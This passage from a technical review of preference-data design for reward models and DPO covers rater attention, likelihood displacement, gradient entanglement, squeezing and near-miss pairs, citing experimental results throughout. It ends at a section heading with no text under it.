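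The filtered reward models were about as accurate on held-out pairs as the others, so the better answers did not come from better ranking overall. When Lin and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the narrowest margins, accuracy fell below 50 per cent. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a related result for prompts. DPO on the tenth of prompts whose preference probabilities varied most across pairs of responses beat DPO on the full dataset.

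### Differences that are close and differences that are hidden

An even split of votes is usually taken to mean that two responses are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that it can also mean that raters failed to notice a large difference. One answer may contain a false claim that takes ten minutes to check, while the raters spend two minutes on the pair and judge by fluency. Xing writes the log-odds of a vote for one response over the other as

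log-odds = η + β × x,

where x is the quality gap that a careful rater would find after considering all the relevant evidence. The attention multiplier β measures how much of that gap affects the vote. The default η covers influences unrelated to quality, such as the order of the responses or an eye-catching layout.

If one pair has a quality gap of 2 and an attention multiplier of 0.1, and another has a gap of 0.2 and a multiplier of 1, the better response wins 55 per cent of votes in both when there is no default. The votes depend only on the product of the gap and the multiplier, so no number of labels can distinguish the two cases if the multiplier is unknown.

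Even when the multiplier β is known, a label's information about the gap is β²p(1 − p), so a tenth of the attention gives a hundredth of the information at the same vote split. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to find out which response is better. For a gap of 2 and an error rate of at most 5 per cent, a majority of three votes is enough at full attention, but at a multiplier of 0.1 every method needs more than 80 labels.

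Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority vote is right for every pair. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A beats B with 60 per cent of votes, A beats C with 60 per cent, and B beats C with 88 per cent because that difference is easy to see. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward of about 1.0, B about 1.1 and C 0. B's large win over C puts it first, although most votes favoured A over B. Pairs with obvious faults can therefore distort what a reward model learns about subtler faults.

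Xing looked for signs of this in public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. If each chatbot had a single reward, the log-odds around any loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, would add to zero. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. Loops that did not add to zero accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from chance. An excess this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

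The misfit is real but small, about 0.001 bits per comparison after correcting for sampling noise. It is also weak evidence about how attentive raters were, because different people used different questions to compare each pair of chatbots, and combining their votes can produce such loops even if every rater is fully attentive. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

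The other case study used a task with known gaps. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The bars differed by zero to three steps. One step changed the log-odds of a choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. Information grows with the square of this change, so near a tie, one label from the most sensitive participant gives about as much information as 36 from the least sensitive. Looking at one bar for a second longer than at the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step. The longer look may be a result of the preference as well as a cause.

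### What raters' time reveals

In the same experiment, people took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the bars differed most. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still little for one trial but far more than the choice carried.

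In the *drift–diffusion model*, a standard psychological account of decisions, evidence builds up at an average speed equal to the quality gap x, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. With the thresholds that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the average decision time is proportional to tanh(x/2)/x. Between gaps of 4 and 6, the share of raters who pick the better response rises only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent, but the average decision time falls by 31 per cent. Response times are therefore most useful for wide gaps, where the labels hardly change.

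Comparing texts takes much longer than comparing bars. Raters in *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, spent about 180 seconds on each comparison, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.92 minutes. At three minutes per label, 100 labels at a gap of 2.4 take five hours, and the 220 or so needed for the same precision at a gap of 1 take eleven hours. Neither study's timing is broken down by gap. If near-ties take longer for texts too, as they did for the bars, the difference in time is larger than this estimate.

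Reading speed and text length also affect response times, so a fast answer from one person may be a slow one for another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within a group, such as the pairs that one rater judged. It ranks the pairs in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in reward. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. The tests on language used agreement between raters instead of response times.

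Xing hopes that response times can also separate a near-tie from a large difference that raters have missed. The bar experiment cannot test this because it had no hidden differences. The drift–diffusion model also casts doubt on it, because if inattention only slows the build-up of evidence from x to β × x, response time depends on the same product as the vote, and the two cases still look alike. A rater who never notices the false claim may decide quickly, on style alone. A designer can raise attention by telling raters what to check, or can use near-miss pairs, whose labels don't depend on anyone noticing the fault.

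## What lowering a rejected response does to a language model

An embedding model can move a stranger's photo away from the anchor without moving any other photo closer. But a language model's probabilities for all possible texts must add up to one, so any probability that training takes from a rejected response has to go to other texts. The DPO loss does not specify which ones.

Suppose a model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.20, the rejected one 0.10 and all other texts together 0.70. Training then changes these to 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. The chosen response was twice as probable as the rejected one and is now ten times as probable, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the model now produces the chosen response half as often, and the texts that gained probability may be worse than either response in the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall in the chosen response's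 probability *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The researchers call it benign if the texts that gain probability are as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

A reward model's scores have no fixed total, so the problem arises only in methods like DPO that train the language model directly on the pairs.

### How the two updates interfere

Training lowers the rejected response by changing parameters that the chosen response also depends on. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that a small step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

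chosen: k (‖g_c‖² − ⟨g_c, g_r⟩)
rejected: k (⟨g_c, g_r⟩ − ‖g_r‖²),

where k is the step size times β times the pair's gradient weight. The inner product ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions. It appears in both lines, which is why Yuan and colleagues call the effect *gradient entanglement*. Both responses lose probability when

‖g_c‖² < ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ < ‖g_r‖².

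In one example, the chosen response's gradient has length 2 and the rejected one's has length 3. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, their inner product is 3, so the chosen response gains 1 (in units of k) and the rejected one loses 6. If the cosine is 0.8, the inner product is 4.8, so the chosen response loses 0.8 and the rejected one loses 4.2. The margin grows in both cases.

If the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses are equally long, their inner product cannot exceed ‖g_c‖², so a small step on the pair cannot lower the chosen response's probability. That probability can fall only if the rejected response's gradient is longer, and Yuan and colleagues often found that it was in practice.

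### Two responses that differ by one word

Yuan and colleagues analyzed the case where the chosen and rejected responses differ in only one token. For example, counting each word as one token, the prompt could be a cheerful message, the chosen response could be "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the rejected response could be the same sentence with "negative" in place of "positive".

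Raising a word's log-probability pushes its score up by 1 minus its probability, so the push is stronger for less probable words. The words "It has a" and the context before them are identical in both responses, so the push up and the push down cancel exactly.

At the fourth word, training raises the probability of "positive" and lowers that of "negative". If the model already gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a small step raises the log-probability of "positive" by 0.2 times the step size. The gain is small because the probability of "positive" is already close to 1.

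The last five words are the same again, but the contexts now differ. Suppose the model gives each of these words a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.6 after "negative", and the rest to a single alternative. The chosen response pushes each word's score up by 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.4. If the contexts are similar enough that both pushes act on the same parameters, as the analysis assumes, the net push is downwards and lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 0.06 per word.

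| Part of the response | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|
| It has a | 0 | 0 |
| positive / negative | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| sentiment based on my judgement | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Whole response | −0.1 | −3.0 |

The label is correct and the model ranks the pair better after the step, but the chosen response has become less likely. It would have become slightly more likely if only three words had followed the word where the responses differ. If the model had still been undecided between "positive" and "negative", the gain at that word would have been 1.0, which would have outweighed the later losses. Displacement may therefore begin only once the model has learned the distinction. This would fit a run in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), in which the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout.

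Yuan and colleagues tested the analysis by training GPT-2, a small language model, on pairs of this kind. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer gained probability. When "sentiment" followed the differing word, the chosen answer lost probability, and with the longer ending it lost more. The gradients of the shared words were very similar, while those of the two differing words pointed in opposing directions. Both responses lost probability in the runs with shared words, although the exact condition for this did not hold. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The condition explains the direction of the effect better than it predicts when the effect will start.

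A near-miss pair can harm the model even when it is labeled correctly, especially if the error comes early and the two responses share a long stretch of text after it.

### Similar to the model, not to the eye

Razin and colleagues found displacement even in one-word answers. They trained models on one prompt at a time, each a question about whether the model agreed with a statement, and repeated each experiment with ten different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

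Yuan and colleagues proved that the chosen word should gain probability when each response is a single word, but they held the network's internal representation of the prompt fixed. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, training also changes that representation. The model scores each possible next word by comparing the representation with that word's vector, and DPO moves the representation in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's.

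In an invented example, one number per word measures how affirmative the word is, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its representation in the direction of the difference between them, −2 − (−3) = +1, which is more affirmative. If the representation moves by half a unit, the score of "Yes" rises by 1, while the scores of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 1.5. Starting probabilities of 0.10 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.05 for "Never" become 0.46, 0.52 and 0.02. Training has strengthened the preference for "No" over "Never", but it has also made "Yes" more than four times as likely.

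For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score that they call CHES, for centered hidden embedding similarity. At each position in a response, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next token. Let H_c and H_r be the sums of these lists over the chosen and the rejected response. The score is

CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖².

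This score has the same form as the gradient entanglement condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, but it uses summed embeddings instead of gradients and needs only one pass of the model over the data, with no training. If both sums have norm 10 and the cosine between them is 0.9, the score is 90 − 100 = −10. If the rejected response is longer and its sum has norm 15, with the same cosine, the score is 135 − 100 = 35. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often the longer one.

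To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each set separately. Chosen responses lost more probability in the sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. A designer therefore can't find the risky pairs by looking for shared wording, because the model may represent two refusals almost identically even when they have no sentence in common.

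Their main experiment used DPO to train models to refuse harmful requests. They took prompts asking for harmful content from SORRY-Bench, a safety test, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. They labelled refusals as better than non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. The models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts. Training on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

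Label errors cannot easily explain this, because Razin and colleagues got similar results when they labelled the same-type pairs at random. The second prediction, that narrow-gap pairs fail mainly because of label errors, therefore leaves out another cause of failure, which a better judge would not remove. The refusal rate rose when they kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, most of which paired a refusal with a non-refusal. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. The damage may be smaller outside safety training. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement there is probably benign in many cases.

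### Lowering what is already improbable

Very dissimilar pairs have a different problem. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how lowering one output's probability affects the others. Lowering an output's log-probability reduces its score by 1 minus its probability and raises every other output's score in proportion to that other output's probability, so the outputs that are already likely gain the most.

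The table shows a single large step (of size 1) on a model with four possible outputs.

| Output | Before (%) | After lowering D (%) | After lowering A instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 89.3 | 74.9 |
| B | 10 | 5.5 | 12.6 |
| C | 9 | 4.9 | 11.3 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Lowering the probability of the likely output A frees probability for all the others. Lowering D's probability frees less than one percentage point, but B and C lose almost half their probability and A gains more than nine points. Ren and Sutherland call this shift towards the most likely output the *squeezing effect*. It gets stronger as the lowered output becomes less likely and as the model assigns more probability to its most likely output.

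In DPO, raising the probability of the chosen response can offset the squeeze at the first word where the two responses differ, because both updates act on the same probability distribution there. After that word, the rejected response has its own context, in which training only lowers the probability of its words. Those changes also affect other texts, including the chosen response, through the shared parameters.

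Unlike an easy negative in contrastive learning, a gibberish rejected response starts DPO with a gradient weight of 0.5. Its tokens are so improbable that DPO pushes them down almost as strongly as it can. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, likewise attributes squeezing to easy negatives whose gradient DPO fails to suppress. SimPO should be less vulnerable because it gives such a pair almost no weight from the first step.

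Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on small Pythia and Qwen models and tracked the probability of many kinds of text, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses. Nearly all of them became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, which shows that probability had concentrated on the top tokens. They suggest that this concentration explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

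Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both responses first, so that the rejected one is no longer improbable when DPO begins. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers were preferred to those of an ordinary DPO model 69 per cent of the time with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports less encouraging results for a model with 410 million parameters. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 12.2 with the extra fine-tuning and by 11.9 without it, though that of unrelated responses fell less with the extra fine-tuning.

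It is also uncertain how far squeezing determines a model's final behaviour, because the theory describes single updates. Wang and colleagues checked, at earlier points in DPO training, whether raising the probability of chosen responses or lowering that of rejected ones had moved the model towards the answers it gave when fully trained. On prompts like those in the training data, the movement came mainly from raising chosen responses. Lowering rejected ones contributed only on a different set of prompts, and only late in training.

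If squeezing does matter, a wider quality gap could do harm, while the first prediction was only that it would stop helping. The risk depends on how improbable the rejected response is, and a bad response, such as a fluent falsehood, can still be fairly probable. Ren and Sutherland suggest that fresh samples from the model often work better than a fixed dataset partly because they stay reasonably probable. But the refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment were also fresh samples from the model, and they caused problems because they were too alike.

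### Adding a term for the chosen response

The obvious reply is to reward the chosen response's probability directly. One way, which a method called CPO uses, is to add a likelihood term to the preference loss:

loss = −log σ(m) − λ log π(y_c | x).

DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model:

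loss = −log σ( m − λ · max(0, log [π_ref(y_c | x) / π(y_c | x)]) ).

Both methods increase q, the ratio of the push on the chosen response to the push on the rejected one, which is 1 in DPO. The chosen response becomes more likely if q is above ⟨g_c, g_r⟩/‖g_c‖², and the rejected one becomes less likely if q is below ‖g_r‖²/⟨g_c, g_r⟩. For the earlier gradients of length 2 and 3 with a cosine of 0.8, both happen when q is between 1.2 and about 1.9. Both responses become less likely below that range and more likely above it.

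With a fixed likelihood term, q does not stay in this range for long. With β at 0.1 and λ at 0.02, q is 1.4 when the pair's gradient weight is 0.5. Once the model has learned the pair and the weight has dropped to 0.1, q is 3, and training raises the probability of the rejected response too. Yuan and colleagues used a λ of 1, so q is 21 even at a weight of 0.5. In their tests of CPO and DPOP, the chosen responses consistently gained probability, as the theory predicts.

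Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived this range in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. They call it the *disentanglement band* and found that CPO often overshoots it. They propose adjusting q throughout training to keep it at ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, which is 1.5 in the example. The table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

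| Training | Mistral 7B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 44.8 |
| DPO, rebalanced | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| CPO | 35.9 | 45.3 |
| CPO, rebalanced | 36.3 | 45.3 |

Plain DPO had badly damaged the Mistral model, and both the likelihood term and the rebalancing avoided this. Where DPO had worked normally, neither made much difference. CPO also omits the reference model, so the likelihood term may not be the only reason it avoided the damage.

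Other recent methods do without a likelihood term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push on rejected responses that have become improbable. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate,

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10)),

where s is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2 and about 0.02 when s is 0.02, so a very improbable response has almost no gradient of its own, like an easy negative in contrastive learning. Besides plain DPO and the extra fine-tuning, they compared this with three other losses. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, and DPO-Shift adjusts the rejected response's term by the same schedule for every pair. The table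 shows average changes in log-probability for the same small model as before.

| Loss | Chosen minus rejected | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| DPO with gate | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO and DPO-Shift produced the largest margins between the chosen and rejected responses but did by far the most damage to everything else, so a large margin is weak evidence that training has gone well.

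Changing the loss works less well for pairs that are too similar. In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but removing the similar pairs raised it more. The disentanglement band may explain this, because its upper end is 1/cos² times its lower end, which is about 1.56 times at a cosine of 0.8 but only 1.02 times at 0.99. When the model represents two responses almost identically, only a very narrow range of balances between the two pushes will make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

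## Textual similarity and quality gap as separate choices

A designer can choose the similarity of the texts and the size of the quality gap separately. In the refusal pairs that did so much damage, the responses resembled each other and neither was clearly better, so the narrow band for near-identical responses is not enough reason to avoid similar pairs in general.

In face recognition, a good hard negative is a lookalike who is certainly someone else. The equivalent preference pair is a near-miss pair, in which the two responses are similar but one is certainly worse. In a narrow-gap pair, the responses are close in quality, but their text may differ and the label may be wrong. This makes the pair more like a negative that may actually show the same person. The evidence for hard negatives therefore supports using near-miss pairs and gives little reason to prefer narrow-gap pairs.

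### Four kinds of pair

Take the question "A coat costs £40 after a 20 per cent discount. What did it cost before?" The chosen response divides 40 by 0.8 in two tidy lines and gets £50. The rejected response could be any of these:

| | Wide quality gap | Narrow quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text | The same two lines, but multiplying 40 by 1.2 to get £48 | The same two lines with "therefore" in place of "so" |
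| Dissimilar text | A chatty paragraph about sales that guesses £60 | A longer solution that sets up an equation and also gets £50 |

The responses in the near-miss pair (top left) differ only in the operation and its result, so nothing else can explain the label. If the only difference were "so" in one response and "therefore" in the other, the label would be arbitrary. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO lacks a learning signal when the chosen and rejected responses come from nearly the same distribution.

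The chatty guess is clearly worse, so its label is reliable. But it differs from the chosen response in length, tone and layout as well as in arithmetic, so the model could learn from this pair either to calculate correctly or just to be brief.

With the two correct solutions, the label is unreliable and the texts still differ in many irrelevant ways. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested what a reward model can learn from such data by swapping the labels on a growing share of Anthropic's public conversations before training. When half the labels were swapped, they were pure noise, yet the rewards did not become random. Their correlation with response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39, although the two figures appear to use different correlation coefficients.

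### How irrelevant features get the credit

Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. One training step on a pair then changes the weight of feature i in proportion to

σ(−m) × (feature i in the chosen response − feature i in the rejected response),

where m is the difference between the two rewards. Every feature that differs gets some of the credit, whether or not it made the response better.

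Irrelevant differences cancel out over many pairs if they are random. In an invented dataset of 100 pairs, the chosen response is always correct, the rejected one is always wrong, and exactly one of the two uses bold type. If the chosen response is the bold one in 50 pairs, the updates to the weight for bold type cancel out at the first step. If it is the bold one in 90 pairs, the net update is 80 units, compared with 100 for correctness, and the reward model starts to give bold type almost as much weight as correctness. In near-miss pairs, both responses have the same formatting, so the weight for bold type doesn't change.

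Geng and colleagues showed how far a language model can extrapolate from a single consistent difference between responses. They built responses with a set number of sections under bold headings and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on them. The table gives the average number of sections in the model's answers to new prompts.

| Training | Sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
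| Imitating responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

Every response in the DPO pairs had fewer headings than the model already wrote. Training the model to imitate the three-section responses lowered its heading count, but training it to prefer them to two-section ones raised the count to 81.1, because the model learned the direction of the difference and kept adding headings until nearly every word was one. Pairs with equal counts barely changed the number of headings it wrote. The effect will rarely be this large in real pairs, which contain other differences that compete with any one feature, but the designer may not know that the feature is there.

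Contrastive learning has the same problem with *shortcut features*, which are easy to learn and sufficient to separate the training examples. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained networks on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. When the comparison was easy, the networks represented colour well and the other two features badly. A lower temperature or harder negatives reversed this. Across 33 networks, a lower training loss went with fewer errors about colour but more about shape and texture, so monitoring the loss would not have revealed the shortcut.

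Robinson and colleagues also proved, for an idealised version of InfoNCE, that a network that minimises the loss discards any feature the anchor shares with the positive and all the negatives. This explains why the network learned colour less well when the negatives became harder. Preference training should do less harm to shared features, because in the additive model above they cancel and their weights don't change. But near-miss pairs that contain only arithmetic slips teach the model nothing about tone or relevance, so a designer who relies on near-miss pairs needs to include many kinds of fault.

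Models can also improve by learning from differences between responses that the preference label was not meant to describe. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematical solutions sampled from a smaller model. It scored about 71.1 per cent on mathematics tests before this training. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised the score most, to 73.0, but the other three combinations of correct and incorrect solutions all reached at least 71.9. One of these preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones, so its gain cannot have come from learning to prefer correct answers.

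### Measuring how much of the difference is quality

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how much of the difference between two responses is worth learning. The name stands for distance-calibrated reward margin, and the formula is

DCRM = (σ(score margin) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1).

Here e is the edit distance between the two responses, which is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator estimates the useful difference, and the denominator estimates the total difference.

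For example, a pair with a score margin of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 40 has a DCRM of about 0.01/441, or 0.000023. A near-miss pair with half the score margin, an edit distance of 20 and a log-probability difference of 10 has a DCRM of about 0.005/31, or 0.00016, which is about seven times as high. The measure is biased against long responses because they usually have larger edit distances. It also reflects any length or formatting bias in the reward model that supplies the scores.

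Huang and Goyal used it to compare three common types of dataset, all built on 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. In the first, a reward model picks the best and worst of five responses from one model. In the second, the responses come from Gemma 2 and Mistral, and the reward model picks the better one. The third uses the same texts as the second but always labels Gemma's response as better, because Gemma is the stronger model. The table shows the results of training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with DPO. Win rates are from AlpacaEval, corrected for length, and DCRM is in units of 0.00001.

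| Source of the two responses | Edit distance | Score margin | DCRM | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 427 | 0.028 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 370 | 0.017 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| Mistral | 526 | 0.021 | 1.6 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 2 and Mistral, labels from reward model | 542 | 0.020 | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 2 and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 542 | 0.010 | 0.4 | 13.3 |

The untrained model's win rate was 12.6 per cent. The results are in the same order as the DCRM values, though the first row has another advantage because its responses come from the model being trained.

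In the last two rows the texts are identical and only the labels differ. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher in about 70 per cent of the pairs. The fixed rule always marked Gemma's response as chosen, so it reversed the labels in the other 30 per cent and favoured Gemma's style in every pair. After training on these pairs, Llama 2 used more emojis and bold text, as Gemma did, and its win rate without the length correction fell from 10.4 to 9.0 per cent. Huang and Goyal found a similar effect in mathematics when they paired human-written solutions with the model's own. Accuracy fell from 23.9 to 18.2 per cent, and the model began to repeat sentences full of digits and nonsensical calculations.

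Across a larger set of training runs, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the score margin alone and −0.51 for edit distance alone. On MT-Bench, the correlation with DCRM was only 0.20.

A more direct test is to select pairs by DCRM. Given N responses from each of two models, *best-of-N² pairing* picks the pair with the highest DCRM from the N × N possible pairs. The next table compares it with picking the pair with the largest score margin from the same responses.

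| Model trained | Source of responses | Largest score margin (%) | Highest DCRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Two other models | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Itself | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Two other models | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 2B | Itself | 27.0 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 2B | Two other models | 24.4 | 26.1 |

Taking edit distance into account improved results in five of the six cases, by up to 2.8 points, despite smaller score margins. For Llama 3.2 with responses from two other models, the average edit distance fell from 495 to 374 tokens and the average score margin fell from 0.038 to 0.032. The paired texts still differed greatly, so the experiment shows that reducing irrelevant differences helps, but it did not test near-miss pairs.

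Choosing pairs by similarity alone helped little. When Huang and Goyal chose the Llama 2 pairs with the smallest distance and ignored the score margin, the win rate was 14.8 per cent, about two points above the untrained model and well below the 22.4 per cent achieved with the full measure. This method selects mostly pairs with similar text and a narrow quality gap.

### Revising and damaging responses

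Sampling seldom produces two responses that differ in just one respect, so several groups have edited one response to make the other. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, call their version CLAIR. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answers a prompt, GPT-4 Turbo improves the answer while changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen response. In one of their examples, the model counted two Paris restaurants in a table that lists three. The revision corrects the number but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so the two responses differ in more than the error. The edit distance between answer and revision averaged 1,108 characters.

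They compared these pairs with two alternatives on the same 32,000 prompts. In one, GPT-4 Turbo judged two samples from the Llama model. In the other, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch, and the Llama answer remained the rejected one. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. It uses the best of 18 checkpoints from each run.

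| Pair | Tokens in common (%) | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples, judged | 39 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Answer and its revision | 43 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Answer and a fresh one from GPT-4 Turbo | 24 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the fresh answers raised the score by 2.45 points, so they were good enough to imitate. Only contrasting them with the model's own answers hurt performance. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that training uses any difference between the responses, and many of the differences in these pairs were unrelated to quality.

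The revised pairs did best of all, but only with *APO-zero*, a loss that treats the two responses separately:

loss = σ(r_r) − σ(r_c),

where r_c and r_r are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. In DPO the pushes on the two responses are always equally strong. Here each push is σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which shrinks as that response's reward moves away from zero. If the chosen response has fallen to −1 and the rejected one to −3, the push on the chosen response is 4.4 times as strong as the other, which helps it to recover. This is the kind of rebalancing that similar pairs need. The advantage over DPO was much smaller on a later version of the test, though, where the revised pairs gained 5.05 points with DPO and 5.95 with APO-zero.

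Damaging a good response is easier, because it doesn't require a model that can improve the answer. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a medical dataset of 130,852 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote a "marginally wrong" version of each good response. The type of error was chosen at random from twelve, including factual inaccuracies, logical flaws, brevity and spelling mistakes. These errors produce very different quality gaps. A false statement about a drug makes a near-miss pair and a misspelt word in a correct diagnosis makes a narrow-gap one, but DPO gives both pairs the same label.

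Damaging responses can also introduce unintended patterns. If every fault is an omission, the rejected response is always shorter, and the model can learn to prefer longer responses. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), on extracting information from pairs of narratives, addresses this by creating most faults by replacing a right item with a wrong one. It also excludes wrong answers whose size differs much from that of the correct answer.

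For reward models, the most thorough method of this kind is Crome, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025). A language model lists the attributes that determine quality, such as factuality, then rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse. Srivastava and colleagues kept only pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was uncertain about, so they also selected hard examples in the contrastive sense.

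Rewriting one attribute tends to change others, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore adds *neutral pairs*, made by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Two answers about boiling eggs, one long and one short, are equally useless to someone asking about tax. Training labels them a tie, with the loss

loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest when the two rewards are equal. These are dissimilar texts with no quality gap, the combination with the least reliable labels when someone has to pick a winner. With an honest label, they teach the reward model what to ignore.

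On RewardBench, a test of whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model based on Gemma 2 scored 79.1 per cent and Crome scored 85.5. Most of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 69.3 to 84.1 per cent. Every version trained with neutral pairs did better than the one trained on edited pairs alone, so near-miss pairs written by a language model don't fully isolate the fault.

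*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with reward models fine-tuned on edited pairs that penalise five known biases. The mismatch with human judgments shrank by 22.8 per cent for vague answers and 17.1 per cent for jargon, but by only 3.4 per cent for length. It grew from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structured formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The original models hadn't overvalued either of these two features compared with people. As with the bold headings, the edited pairs didn't show how far to adjust, and training pushed the models too far the other way.

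### When very similar pairs do harm

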